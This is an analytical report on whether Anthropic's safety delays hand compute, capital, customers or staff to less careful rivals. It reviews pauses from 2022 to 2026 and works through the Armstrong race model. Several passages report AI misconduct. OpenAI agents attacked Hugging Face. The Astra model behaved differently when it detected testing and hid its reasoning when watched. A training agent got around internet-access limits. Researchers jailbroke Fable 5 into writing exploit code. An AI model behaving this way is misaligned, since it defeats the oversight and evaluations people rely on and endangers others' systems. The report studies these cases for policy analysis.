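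| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave? | Builds rival models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | Only on default | No |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 | Yes |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract | Yes |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract | Yes |
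| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaches the contract or fails to deliver | Yes |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery | No |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Partly | No |

Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon a minimum amount even if it doesn't use the chips. An earlier draft of its stock-market prospectus put total commitments at $518 billion, and CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that about 80% of that sum either could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cautions that the published figures count different things, so the share may differ for the later total.

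A developer that has to pay for its chips either way has good reason to keep using them, and Anthropic could do that quite easily. It manages its compute as a single pool for all its work. In the first half of 2026, at least 66% of its compute spending went on training, research and internal use, and at most 27% on serving paying customers. If it moved half of the first share to customers, it could serve more than twice as many requests. Anthropic says demand exceeds its compute, so it could probably sell at least some of that capacity, but it might struggle to sell all of it while rivals released newer models. It could also use some of the chips for safety research, though it doesn't disclose how much compute that work takes.

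Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is the one most likely to help a less careful rival, because SpaceX owns xAI. In a May filing quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX disclosed that it was renting Anthropic part of Colossus and Colossus II, and training its own Grok 5 at Colossus II. The rent was then $1.25 billion a month. Under the current terms it rises to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered, roughly twice Anthropic's monthly spending on all its compute in the first half of the year. If Anthropic gave up this capacity, xAI could have it back as early as spring 2027.

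But either side can cancel, so SpaceX will soon be able to take the capacity back whatever Anthropic does. SpaceX has chosen to rent it out, presumably because it values the money more than the extra training. If Anthropic left, SpaceX might train larger models itself or find another tenant, but it would lose a large source of income in the meantime.

Google and Amazon have more complicated interests. Both sell Anthropic compute and build models that compete with Claude, and each holds a stake that was worth more than $100 billion at Anthropic's listing price. They also resell Claude, and 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 went through their cloud platforms, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). If Anthropic fell behind, Google would gain as a rival but lose as an investor, supplier and reseller. Google would still have to honour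 its contracts, but it could favour its own models when allocating new chips.

These contracts offer less protection against a constraint that lasts for years. Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, that it competes for compute with some of the world's largest technology companies. If Anthropic stopped ordering, those companies would probably buy much of the compute it left. It might also have to give up hardware it had already ordered. Tom's Hardware estimates that five of Anthropic's largest deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver, while its third-quarter revenue works out at about $68 billion a year. Anthropic warns that slower growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A constraint that stopped its revenue from growing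 for years could create that risk, though a delay of a few weeks hardly would.

### Capital

Investors can't move money that Anthropic has already raised to a rival. When a shareholder sells, another investor buys the shares and the company keeps its cash. A lower share price hurts Anthropic mainly by making new money more expensive to raise and by reducing the value of the shares it gives its staff.

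Anthropic has enough money to get through a short delay. Its share sale and private placement totalled more than $107 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, the largest such sum in history, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). It already had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and only $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due in the 12 months after that. Shareholders also have little power to make it go faster, because the founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors.

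If Anthropic became less attractive, investors might put new money into its rivals or take it out of AI altogether. Some evidence suggests that the leading companies compete for the same money. In October, OpenAI was hurrying to secure commitments from investors before Anthropic listed, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. But Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicts that most large institutions will hold a spread of the big AI companies, which would give them less reason to choose between them. Index funds don't make that choice, and one research firm expects them to buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, according to bdnews24's *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026).

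Investors also tend to gain or lose confidence in the whole sector at once. After the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November, prospective buyers lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value from about $1.4–1.5 trillion to $1.2–1.3 trillion. If investors took a safety pause as a sign that AI was more dangerous or less profitable than they had hoped, rivals might also find it harder to raise money, but if they saw it as one company's problem, rivals would benefit. The November fall followed general market news, so we can't tell from it which reaction is more likely.

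More money would not necessarily make a rival much faster. Anthropic told investors that the supply of compute, more than anything else, will limit the use of advanced AI. If chips are that scarce, some of the extra money would raise their price instead of increasing the supply. The less careful American rivals also aren't obviously short of money. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June, and Meta has a large advertising business.

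### Customers

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use, so they can leave much faster than a supplier can reassign its chips. Ramp, a company that handles cards and bills for businesses, analyzed its payments data in *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026). It found that 52% of the businesses that paid Anthropic or OpenAI paid both, and that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched to it from another provider. A business with both accounts can move work from one to the other without signing a new contract.

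Customers also seem to want new models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. This suggests a long release delay would cost a lot of revenue, though probably less than the figure implies, because many of these customers moved up from an older Claude and might have kept paying for it if Anthropic hadn't replaced it.

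Two episodes suggest that a short setback does less damage. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that Anthropic's models were relatively weak in the third quarter of 2026 and that it struggled against OpenAI. Its revenue still rose 47% from the previous quarter, though it had grown far faster in the quarter before that. In June, US export restrictions led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its newest models for all customers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), whose figures run to June, nevertheless reports that the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose 1.4 points to 42.4%. But Ramp's index counts a business as a customer however little it spends, so it could miss a large drop in use.

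Most business customers who left Anthropic would probably go to OpenAI, since many already have an account there. Few seem likely to move entirely to Chinese or other open-weight models. Among businesses on platforms that offer such models, 93.2% also paid Anthropic, so they appear to be adding cheaper models without dropping the expensive ones. Open models take a lot of the simpler work. In August, they processed more than half of the text handled by Vercel, a platform for software developers, up from 13% in April. Yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. ChinaTalk likewise argues that revenue lost by US labs would not necessarily go to Chinese ones.

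### The Defense Department's break with Anthropic

A customer who leaves because of a safety rule will look for a supplier without that rule, so this kind of loss is more likely to benefit a less careful rival. The best-known case is Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department during negotiations over a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic would not let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose.

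On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and required military contractors to cut ties with it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. A judge in California blocked these measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that the designation was illegal. But on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation made under a different rule. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, and the company said it was considering further review.

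Whoever took over this work gained little money from it, since even the full $200 million is only about 1% of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter. A rival could gain more from the experience and the military contacts, or from other suppliers learning that they can lose a customer by refusing a use.

Even this customer was slow to leave. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that a month after the order, Claude was still deeply embedded in military systems and in use for the bombing campaign in Iran. Removal was still under way in September. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that the government had meanwhile kept talking to Anthropic about using its Mythos model.

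The dispute doesn't seem to have driven away many other customers. In April, Anthropic passed OpenAI for the first time in the share of US businesses paying for its products, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. The March court order may have helped by lifting the threat to contractors. But Anthropic had refused to allow certain uses of a leading model, and customers might be less patient with a company whose models had fallen behind.

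### Staff

Staff can leave at any time, but recent moves have mostly been towards Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports data from the UK firm Zeki on 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. A company that is growing quickly will have a high ratio even if its staff leave at an ordinary rate.

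Retention figures show a smaller difference. The venture capital firm SignalFire found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Anthropic was small and new then, so its figure is based on relatively few people.

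In 2025, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg made personal offers to leading researchers at several labs, including Anthropic. OODA Loop reports that Amodei refused to match the offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. According to OODA Loop, he also said his employees were staying anyway, which is his own account but fits the retention figures. Amodei says many people join Anthropic because of its responsible practices. Those people seem less likely than most to leave over a safety delay.

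But they were also joining a leading lab, and Google DeepMind's experience suggests that this matters to staff. Its ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in 2023 to about 2 in 2026. Current and former staff told Nolan that people left partly because they were frustrated with Google's place in the AI race, and also because of low morale, large offers from rivals and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they listed. Of those who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If people leaving a slowed Anthropic made similar choices, perhaps a fifth would go to Meta, a less careful rival.

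xAI would probably attract fewer of them. TensorFeed, a little-known news site, reports that none of xAI's 11 co-founders were still there by April 2026. If that is right, xAI has had trouble keeping even the people who started it. Money could still attract new staff, but someone leaving Anthropic would have several better-regarded labs to choose from.

Nearly all of a lab's staff can threaten to leave at once, as OpenAI found in November 2023. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and compute supplier, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and OpenAI brought Altman back within five days. If they had gone to Microsoft, it would have gained most of a leading lab's staff in about a week.

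The threat was credible because Microsoft had the money and chips to put the employees to work immediately. But the staff were defending a popular leader and the value of their shares, and the board had not announced a slowdown. Anthropic's founders control the company and chose the delay themselves, so a similar revolt there seems unlikely. The episode is more relevant to cases where a board or regulator slows a lab against its leaders' wishes.

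UA.News reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety, security and compliance during the current delay, and that more than 100 others are following. This keeps them away from rivals, at least for a while. An engineer who joined to build the best models may be happy to do compliance work for six weeks but not for two years.

### How long the ties last

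Several of Anthropic's ties to these resources weaken in the first half of 2027. From early in the year, either side can cancel the SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice. Most employees can sell only a small part of their shares at first, but the restrictions end by mid-May for everyone except the founders and the largest holders. By then, Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, will be about eight months old, and Claude Fable 5.2 about six. A constraint lasting a year or more would still be in force when these changes matter, unlike a six-week delay.

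In the table, "less careful rival" means xAI, Meta or a Chinese developer. The amounts are rough judgements and would be larger if OpenAI and Google also counted as less careful.

| Resource | Reaches a less careful rival in a six-week delay | Reaches one under a constraint of a year or more | How fast it could move | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Almost none | Possibly a lot, if xAI takes back the SpaceX capacity and uses it for training | Months for the SpaceX capacity, years for most of the rest | Strong on contract terms, weak on who would use the chips |
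| Capital | Almost none | Some new investment, unless investors leave the whole sector | Days for share prices, months for new funding | Weak |
| Customers | Very little | A small share, since most would go to OpenAI or Google | Days for businesses with several accounts, months where Claude is deeply embedded | Moderate |
| Staff | Very little | Perhaps a fifth of those who leave, mainly to Meta | Weeks, or days if a whole team moves | Moderate on past moves, weak on how a slowdown would change them |

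## What happened when developers held back, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, Anthropic and OpenAI have each held back models or training runs, and in one case the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model. These episodes are the most direct evidence available on whether a developer that slows down falls behind and whether its rivals change speed.

| Episode | What the developer held back | For how long | Leader before | Leader after |
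|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2022 | First public release | About six months | Unclear | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, February to June 2026 | General release | About four months | OpenAI, on a disputed estimate | Anthropic or OpenAI by September, depending on the measure |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | All access, after a government order | 18 days | No reliable estimate | No clear change |
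| OpenAI, August to November 2026 | Some training, and the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Weeks | Anthropic or OpenAI, depending on the measure | Anthropic, with OpenAI and Google close behind |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Pretraining, and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks | Anthropic, narrowly | Too early to say |

### Claude in 2022

Anthropic had a first version of Claude in 2022 but delayed its release by roughly six months. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei says the company was unsure how safe such a new technology was and did not want to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, before Claude came out, and the race started anyway. Amodei thinks Anthropic arguably could have had ChatGPT's success, and says waiting had "real commercial consequences".

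The delay seems to have gained little time. If Anthropic was ready first, it put off the arrival of a popular chatbot only until OpenAI launched one. This fits the rule that a developer acting alone can't delay the frontier by more than its lead. Nothing suggests that OpenAI slowed down in response, and it may not have known about the delay.

The delay's effect on Anthropic is harder to judge. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, but releasing Claude sooner would not by itself have made Claude a better model. Earlier revenue might have paid for more compute and so for a stronger successor. Still, missing the start of the chatbot boom did not keep Anthropic from the frontier. It took the lead with Claude 3 Opus in early 2024, and two years later it passed OpenAI in the share of US businesses paying for its products.

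The evidence about Anthropic's motives is Amodei's account, given after ChatGPT had become a huge success. A company that is unsure whether a product is safe may also be unsure whether it is good enough to sell, so Anthropic might have waited for some of those six months even without safety concerns.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had trained a model of the Mythos class by February 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model's hacking abilities made it too dangerous to release to the public. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* reports that about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, got access through a closed programme called Project Glasswing. The aim was to let them fix flaws in important software first. Zvi Mowshowitz's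 *Claude Mythos* mentions only one precedent, GPT-2, which OpenAI withheld at first out of general caution, before it knew what the model could do.

On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of this class, with strong safeguards. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Amodei cited the four-month hold to defend the company's record. Tech Trenches quotes him as writing that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of the hold.

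Outsiders can't confirm that the lead was that long. The analyst Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's internal scores to Epoch's public scale and found that Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this comparison is meaningful but reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes it. If Naam is right, Anthropic had only a small general lead to lose, though it may have been further ahead in hacking.

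Anthropic delayed only the release, so it probably lost little technical ground. OpenAI kept working on a large new model, code-named Spud, and planned to limit a separate cybersecurity product to a small group of partners. There is no sign that OpenAI slowed or sped up its research.

The hold provided some early warning. Big Technology mentions reports that the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve warned major banks about the new risks. 凤凰网 reports that, according to Amodei, the four months gave many companies time to prepare for AI with strong hacking abilities. But Tech Trenches writes that an unauthorised group got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

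Big Technology also asks whether the talk of danger was marketing, or a cover for having too little compute to serve the model to everyone. Mowshowitz believed Anthropic, because the largest technology and security companies were cooperating and a false claim would quickly have backfired. But Anthropic could have had both a dangerous model and too few chips. If so, it could not have sold much access anyway, and holding the model back cost it less than Amodei suggests.

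### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after customers gained access to Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from the model and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the order was an export control directive from the Commerce Department and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

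The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would comply but disagreed that such a narrow finding justified recalling the model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before.

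The government imposed this restraint on Anthropic, so the case is closer to a regulator stopping one company and leaving the others alone. By Anthropic's account, the order did little for safety while it lasted. When the company tested other models, even Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The government may also have worried about what else the technique would unlock.

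The suspension seems to have done Anthropic little harm. Its share of business customers rose that month in Ramp's data. But few customers could have come to depend on a model they had used for three days, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Rivals had no time to build anything new in 18 days. The order may have disrupted Anthropic's research, because foreign employees lost access too, but the company has not said by how much.

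### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI began holding back after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) says the company paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests when it found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the pause ended on 28 August. The company also stopped some other reinforcement learning for two weeks that month. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

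The extra weeks did not settle whether Astra was safe. Rodriguez says that about half the time, the model could tell it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not judge the model's safety, and OpenAI released it anyway. The delay therefore improved safety less than its length might suggest, although it gave OpenAI time to improve its security.

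In late September OpenAI paused again, stopping most training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that it did so after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* reports that on 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI had planned to release that model in October, according to Reuters.

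OpenAI stayed near the frontier, one point behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index in late October and three points behind in mid-November. If it had released GPT-6.1 Astra instead of shelving it, OpenAI might have held first place for a few weeks at most. The top score was 59 at the end of October, so a model three points better than GPT-6 Astra would have led until Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

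Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. These companies must have done most of the work before OpenAI paused, so the release dates are weak evidence of whether they sped up. But by late October Anthropic had decided to postpone pretraining its next model. It might have been reacting to OpenAI's pause, or to the same run of incidents, several of which involved its own models.

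The scores also can't show everything OpenAI lost by pausing. A pause in August or September affects models released months later, and nobody outside the company knows how far along GPT-6.2 Astra was when training stopped.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. He said in a statement quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* that no security incident had prompted the delay. This episode is the closest to the restraint that Anthropic's policy warns about, because the company chose to delay while it led on public measures, and the delay affects when it can make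 a new model as well as when it can sell it.

Smaller-scale research continued during the delay. But Mynavi News reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of staff to safety and security, mainly from the teams that work on reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). These teams do much of the work of making models more capable and cheaper to run, so losing those people could slow Anthropic even after pretraining begins.

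Amodei says the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though the number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were. The company has also begun requiring its most sensitive training and inference to run on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. It is reviewing its pretraining data and the practice tasks it uses for reinforcement learning to improve alignment.

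During the 14-day waiting period, staff may not use any new model that advances the frontier to build more capable ones. They can still use it for safety and security research once they have confirmed it is safe to use internally. The wait gives people time to study a model before it is used to build its successor. Amodei may lengthen it, and he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic checks whether the company keeps to the 14 days, and that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work. Safety work can be hard to separate from other research. For example, research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful.

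Anthropic has also held back finished models. According to Reuters, the company postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. The internal delay may slow research more than the release pause does, because it limits which models Anthropic's own staff can use. During the release pause, Anthropic still had a new product to sell, because it had released Fable 5.2 three weeks before the announcement.

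Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic for the dates because, as Tech Trenches notes, nobody else saw the original schedule or will see the day pretraining starts. Tech Trenches still believes the company did postpone something, since the stock-market prospectus of 26 October disclosed a delay of "more than a month" and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But the prospectus doesn't rule out other causes. Large training runs can slip for technical reasons, and a company could describe some of that delay as caution.

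Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, 12 days before Amodei's announcement, so Neon can't have been a response to it. Google could have read about the delay in the prospectus, but three weeks is too short to build a frontier model. Neon's release shows that a rival four points behind Anthropic was still advancing when Anthropic held back. If the delay made Google go faster, the effect would appear only in models that Google releases in 2027.

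Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Tech Trenches points out that the share-index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forces index funds to buy. The rise is therefore weak evidence about how much the delay hurt the company. One day's market share would also be weak evidence, because customers may take months to move their work and a single new release can briefly change which model they use.

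### How much the November measures would slow dangerous capabilities

The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of Anthropic's measures with a model of how AI might take over AI research. Lifland reports that postponing pretraining by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

Delaying a pretraining run by six weeks probably sets overall progress back by only a few days, because pretraining is just one source of progress. During the delay, researchers can keep improving their methods and training existing models further, and the delayed run can then use what they learn. If dangerous capabilities are still several models away, the timing of later runs also matters, and that may depend more on when new chips arrive than on when this run began.

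The estimated delay from the waiting period is larger. If Anthropic kept up a 14-day wait the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Repeated waits add up. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each new model makes research 25% faster than the one before. Work that takes 14 days with the old model would take 11.2 days with the new one, so each wait delays research by 2.8 days, and five waits delay it by two weeks. If each new model doubled the speed of research, a single wait would delay it by seven days. The waiting period therefore matters more as AI does more of the research, while a one-off delay to pretraining has no such effect.

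Lifland cautions that the waiting-period estimates are uncertain and are medians of wide ranges. They also depend on Anthropic continuing what it calls an experiment. AI Futures Project favours a pause much longer than six weeks, so it may be more inclined than most to call Anthropic's measures small. If only Anthropic waits, OpenAI or Google may reach the same capability first, and the world would then gain less time than Anthropic loses.

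If the estimate for pretraining is roughly right, the delay could hardly make Anthropic lose its place, since even a developer with a two-week lead would still be ahead after losing three days. But the delay also gives the rest of the world only about three more days to prepare, so most of its value has to come from the safety work Anthropic does in the meantime. Amodei calls the six weeks very substantial. That may be true for the date of the company's next product, but the delay may barely change when AI becomes dangerous.

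### What short pauses say about long ones

The longest of these episodes lasted about six months and delayed only a model's release. The known pauses in training lasted weeks, so contracts, staff and investment had little time to move to rivals.

Anthropic or OpenAI could also have lost the full six weeks of a pause without it clearly showing in the scores, since Epoch's index can't reliably show even a two-month gap.

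Developers also choose when to hold back, and they may do so mostly when they have little to lose. Anthropic limited Mythos when it may have lacked the chips to serve it, and postponed pretraining while it had a new model on sale and was raising a record sum from investors. A developer could lose much more by pausing at a worse moment. In some cases developers had little choice. The government imposed the Fable suspension, and OpenAI paused after incidents that had drawn public attention. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but thinks that at other times circumstances forced its decisions in ways that aren't obvious.

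The autumn episodes overlapped as well. OpenAI held back in August and September, and by late October Anthropic had decided on a delay of its own. Each company slowed down while at least one of its main rivals was also holding back, so the close scores in November may partly reflect restraint by both.

No clearly less careful developer took the lead in any of these episodes. xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies stayed behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the main capability indices. This counts against the idea that any restraint by a careful developer quickly puts a careless one in front. But most of the delays were shorter than those companies' lag, so someone who believes Anthropic's argument would have expected the same result.

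A better test would be a long pause by a clear leader while its rivals carried on, and none of these cases comes close. OpenAI's lead with GPT-4 in 2023 was long enough for such a test, but the company announced no pause. If Anthropic extends its current delay for several months while OpenAI and Google continue, the effect on its position should be large enough to measure.

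## What formal race models say about one-sided restraint

The pauses of 2022 to 2026 were too short to show what a long one would do. In a formal model, a theorist can make one developer hold back for an entire race and work out how the others respond. The result follows from the model's assumptions, so it isn't evidence of how OpenAI or Google would behave. But it shows what someone has to assume to conclude that restraint by a careful developer makes the world less safe.

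### The Armstrong model

An early and still widely cited model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first, which ends the race, so the losers' precautions make no difference. The winning project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s.

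Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners, but it can gain a lot when µ is small.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is called enmity. A team doesn't care who succeeds when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. Enmity is about who ends up with a working AI, so it differs from believing that rivals are careless.

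The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own safety level. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost are equal when:

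s = µ/(en), or 1 if that is larger

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team wins and sets s = ∆/e, where ∆ is its lead over the second team. To beat a leader at that safety level, the second team would have to take so much risk that it prefers to lose.

These formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ = 1.

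| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In this table, more teams and more enmity both raise the risk. Adding teams can also lower the risk, but only if skill matters a lot and each team knows its own capability but not the others'. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

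The race is always safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak takes fewer safety precautions to compensate, and a leader does the same to stay ahead when it learns that a rival is close.

### One team commits to full safety

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a team that commits to safety while its rival makes no such commitment, or teams that differ in how much they care about avoiding disaster. But their definitions are enough to work out both cases.

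Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are equal, and e = 1. If both start at a safety level of 0.8, either can drop to 0.79 and win for certain. The other then drops to 0.78, and so on until both reach zero, where disaster is certain.

Now suppose A commits to complete safety and B believes it. B can win with a safety level of 0.99, and going lower would only add to its own risk of disaster. A loses the race, but the risk of disaster falls from 100% to about 1%. If enmity is below 1, A is better off too, because it prefers a rival's success to a disaster.

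Restraint looks better when capabilities are equal and known than it otherwise would, because competition is then as fierce as it can be. If neither team knows any capabilities and µ = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5 when they compete, and the risk is 50%. If A commits to full safety and B chooses safety level s, B loses only when A's capability exceeds its own by more than 1 − s, which has a probability of s²/2. B's best choice is then about 0.82, with which it wins two-thirds of the time, and the risk is 12%.

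The result changes if B doesn't care about safety and takes no precautions regardless of what A does. If the two have equal capabilities, disaster is certain whether or not A competes, so A's restraint neither helps nor harms. If A has a lead, it can reduce the risk by competing, which is Anthropic's argument in its simplest form. For example, if A is ahead by 0.6, it can beat B with a safety level just under 0.6, and the risk of disaster is about 40%. If A insists on full safety, B wins and disaster is certain.

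| Capabilities (e = 1) | B cares about safety: both compete | B cares about safety: A fully safe | B takes no precautions: A competes | B takes no precautions: A fully safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, known | 100% | About 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Unknown to both teams (µ = 1) | 50% | 12% | 93% | 100% |
| A ahead by 0.2, known | 80% | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| A ahead by 0.6, known | 40% | 60% | 40% | 100% |

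So the case against restraint depends heavily on rivals differing in how careful they are, which the original model leaves out. But the bottom row shows that restraint can also raise the risk when A and B dislike disaster equally. When A is ahead by 0.6 and commits to full safety, B has to cut its own safety to 0.4 to win, and the risk rises from 40% to 60%. With e = 1, restraint raises the risk whenever A's lead is more than half of what a developer gives up for complete safety.

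Partial restraint can also increase the risk. Suppose A is ahead by 0.2 and raises its safety from 0.2 to 0.3. B can now win with a safety level just under 0.1, so the risk rises from 80% to about 90%. A has to raise its safety above 0.4 to bring the risk below the original 80%.

Full restraint by A can help even if B is less careful than A. With a lead of 0.2, A can maintain a safety level of only 0.2 while it competes. If B would take more precautions than that once A stopped competing, A's restraint makes the world safer. The ratings and tests described earlier don't settle whether B would, because they measure how companies behave while they are all competing.

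Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close together and differ only modestly in how careful they are, so they look more like the cases where restraint helps. A rival like xAI looks more like the careless B. But nobody can convert a two-month lead into a number on this scale. Restraint also helps only if B believes that A will keep its commitment, because B still has a reason to hurry if it expects A to resume.

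### Evolutionary models

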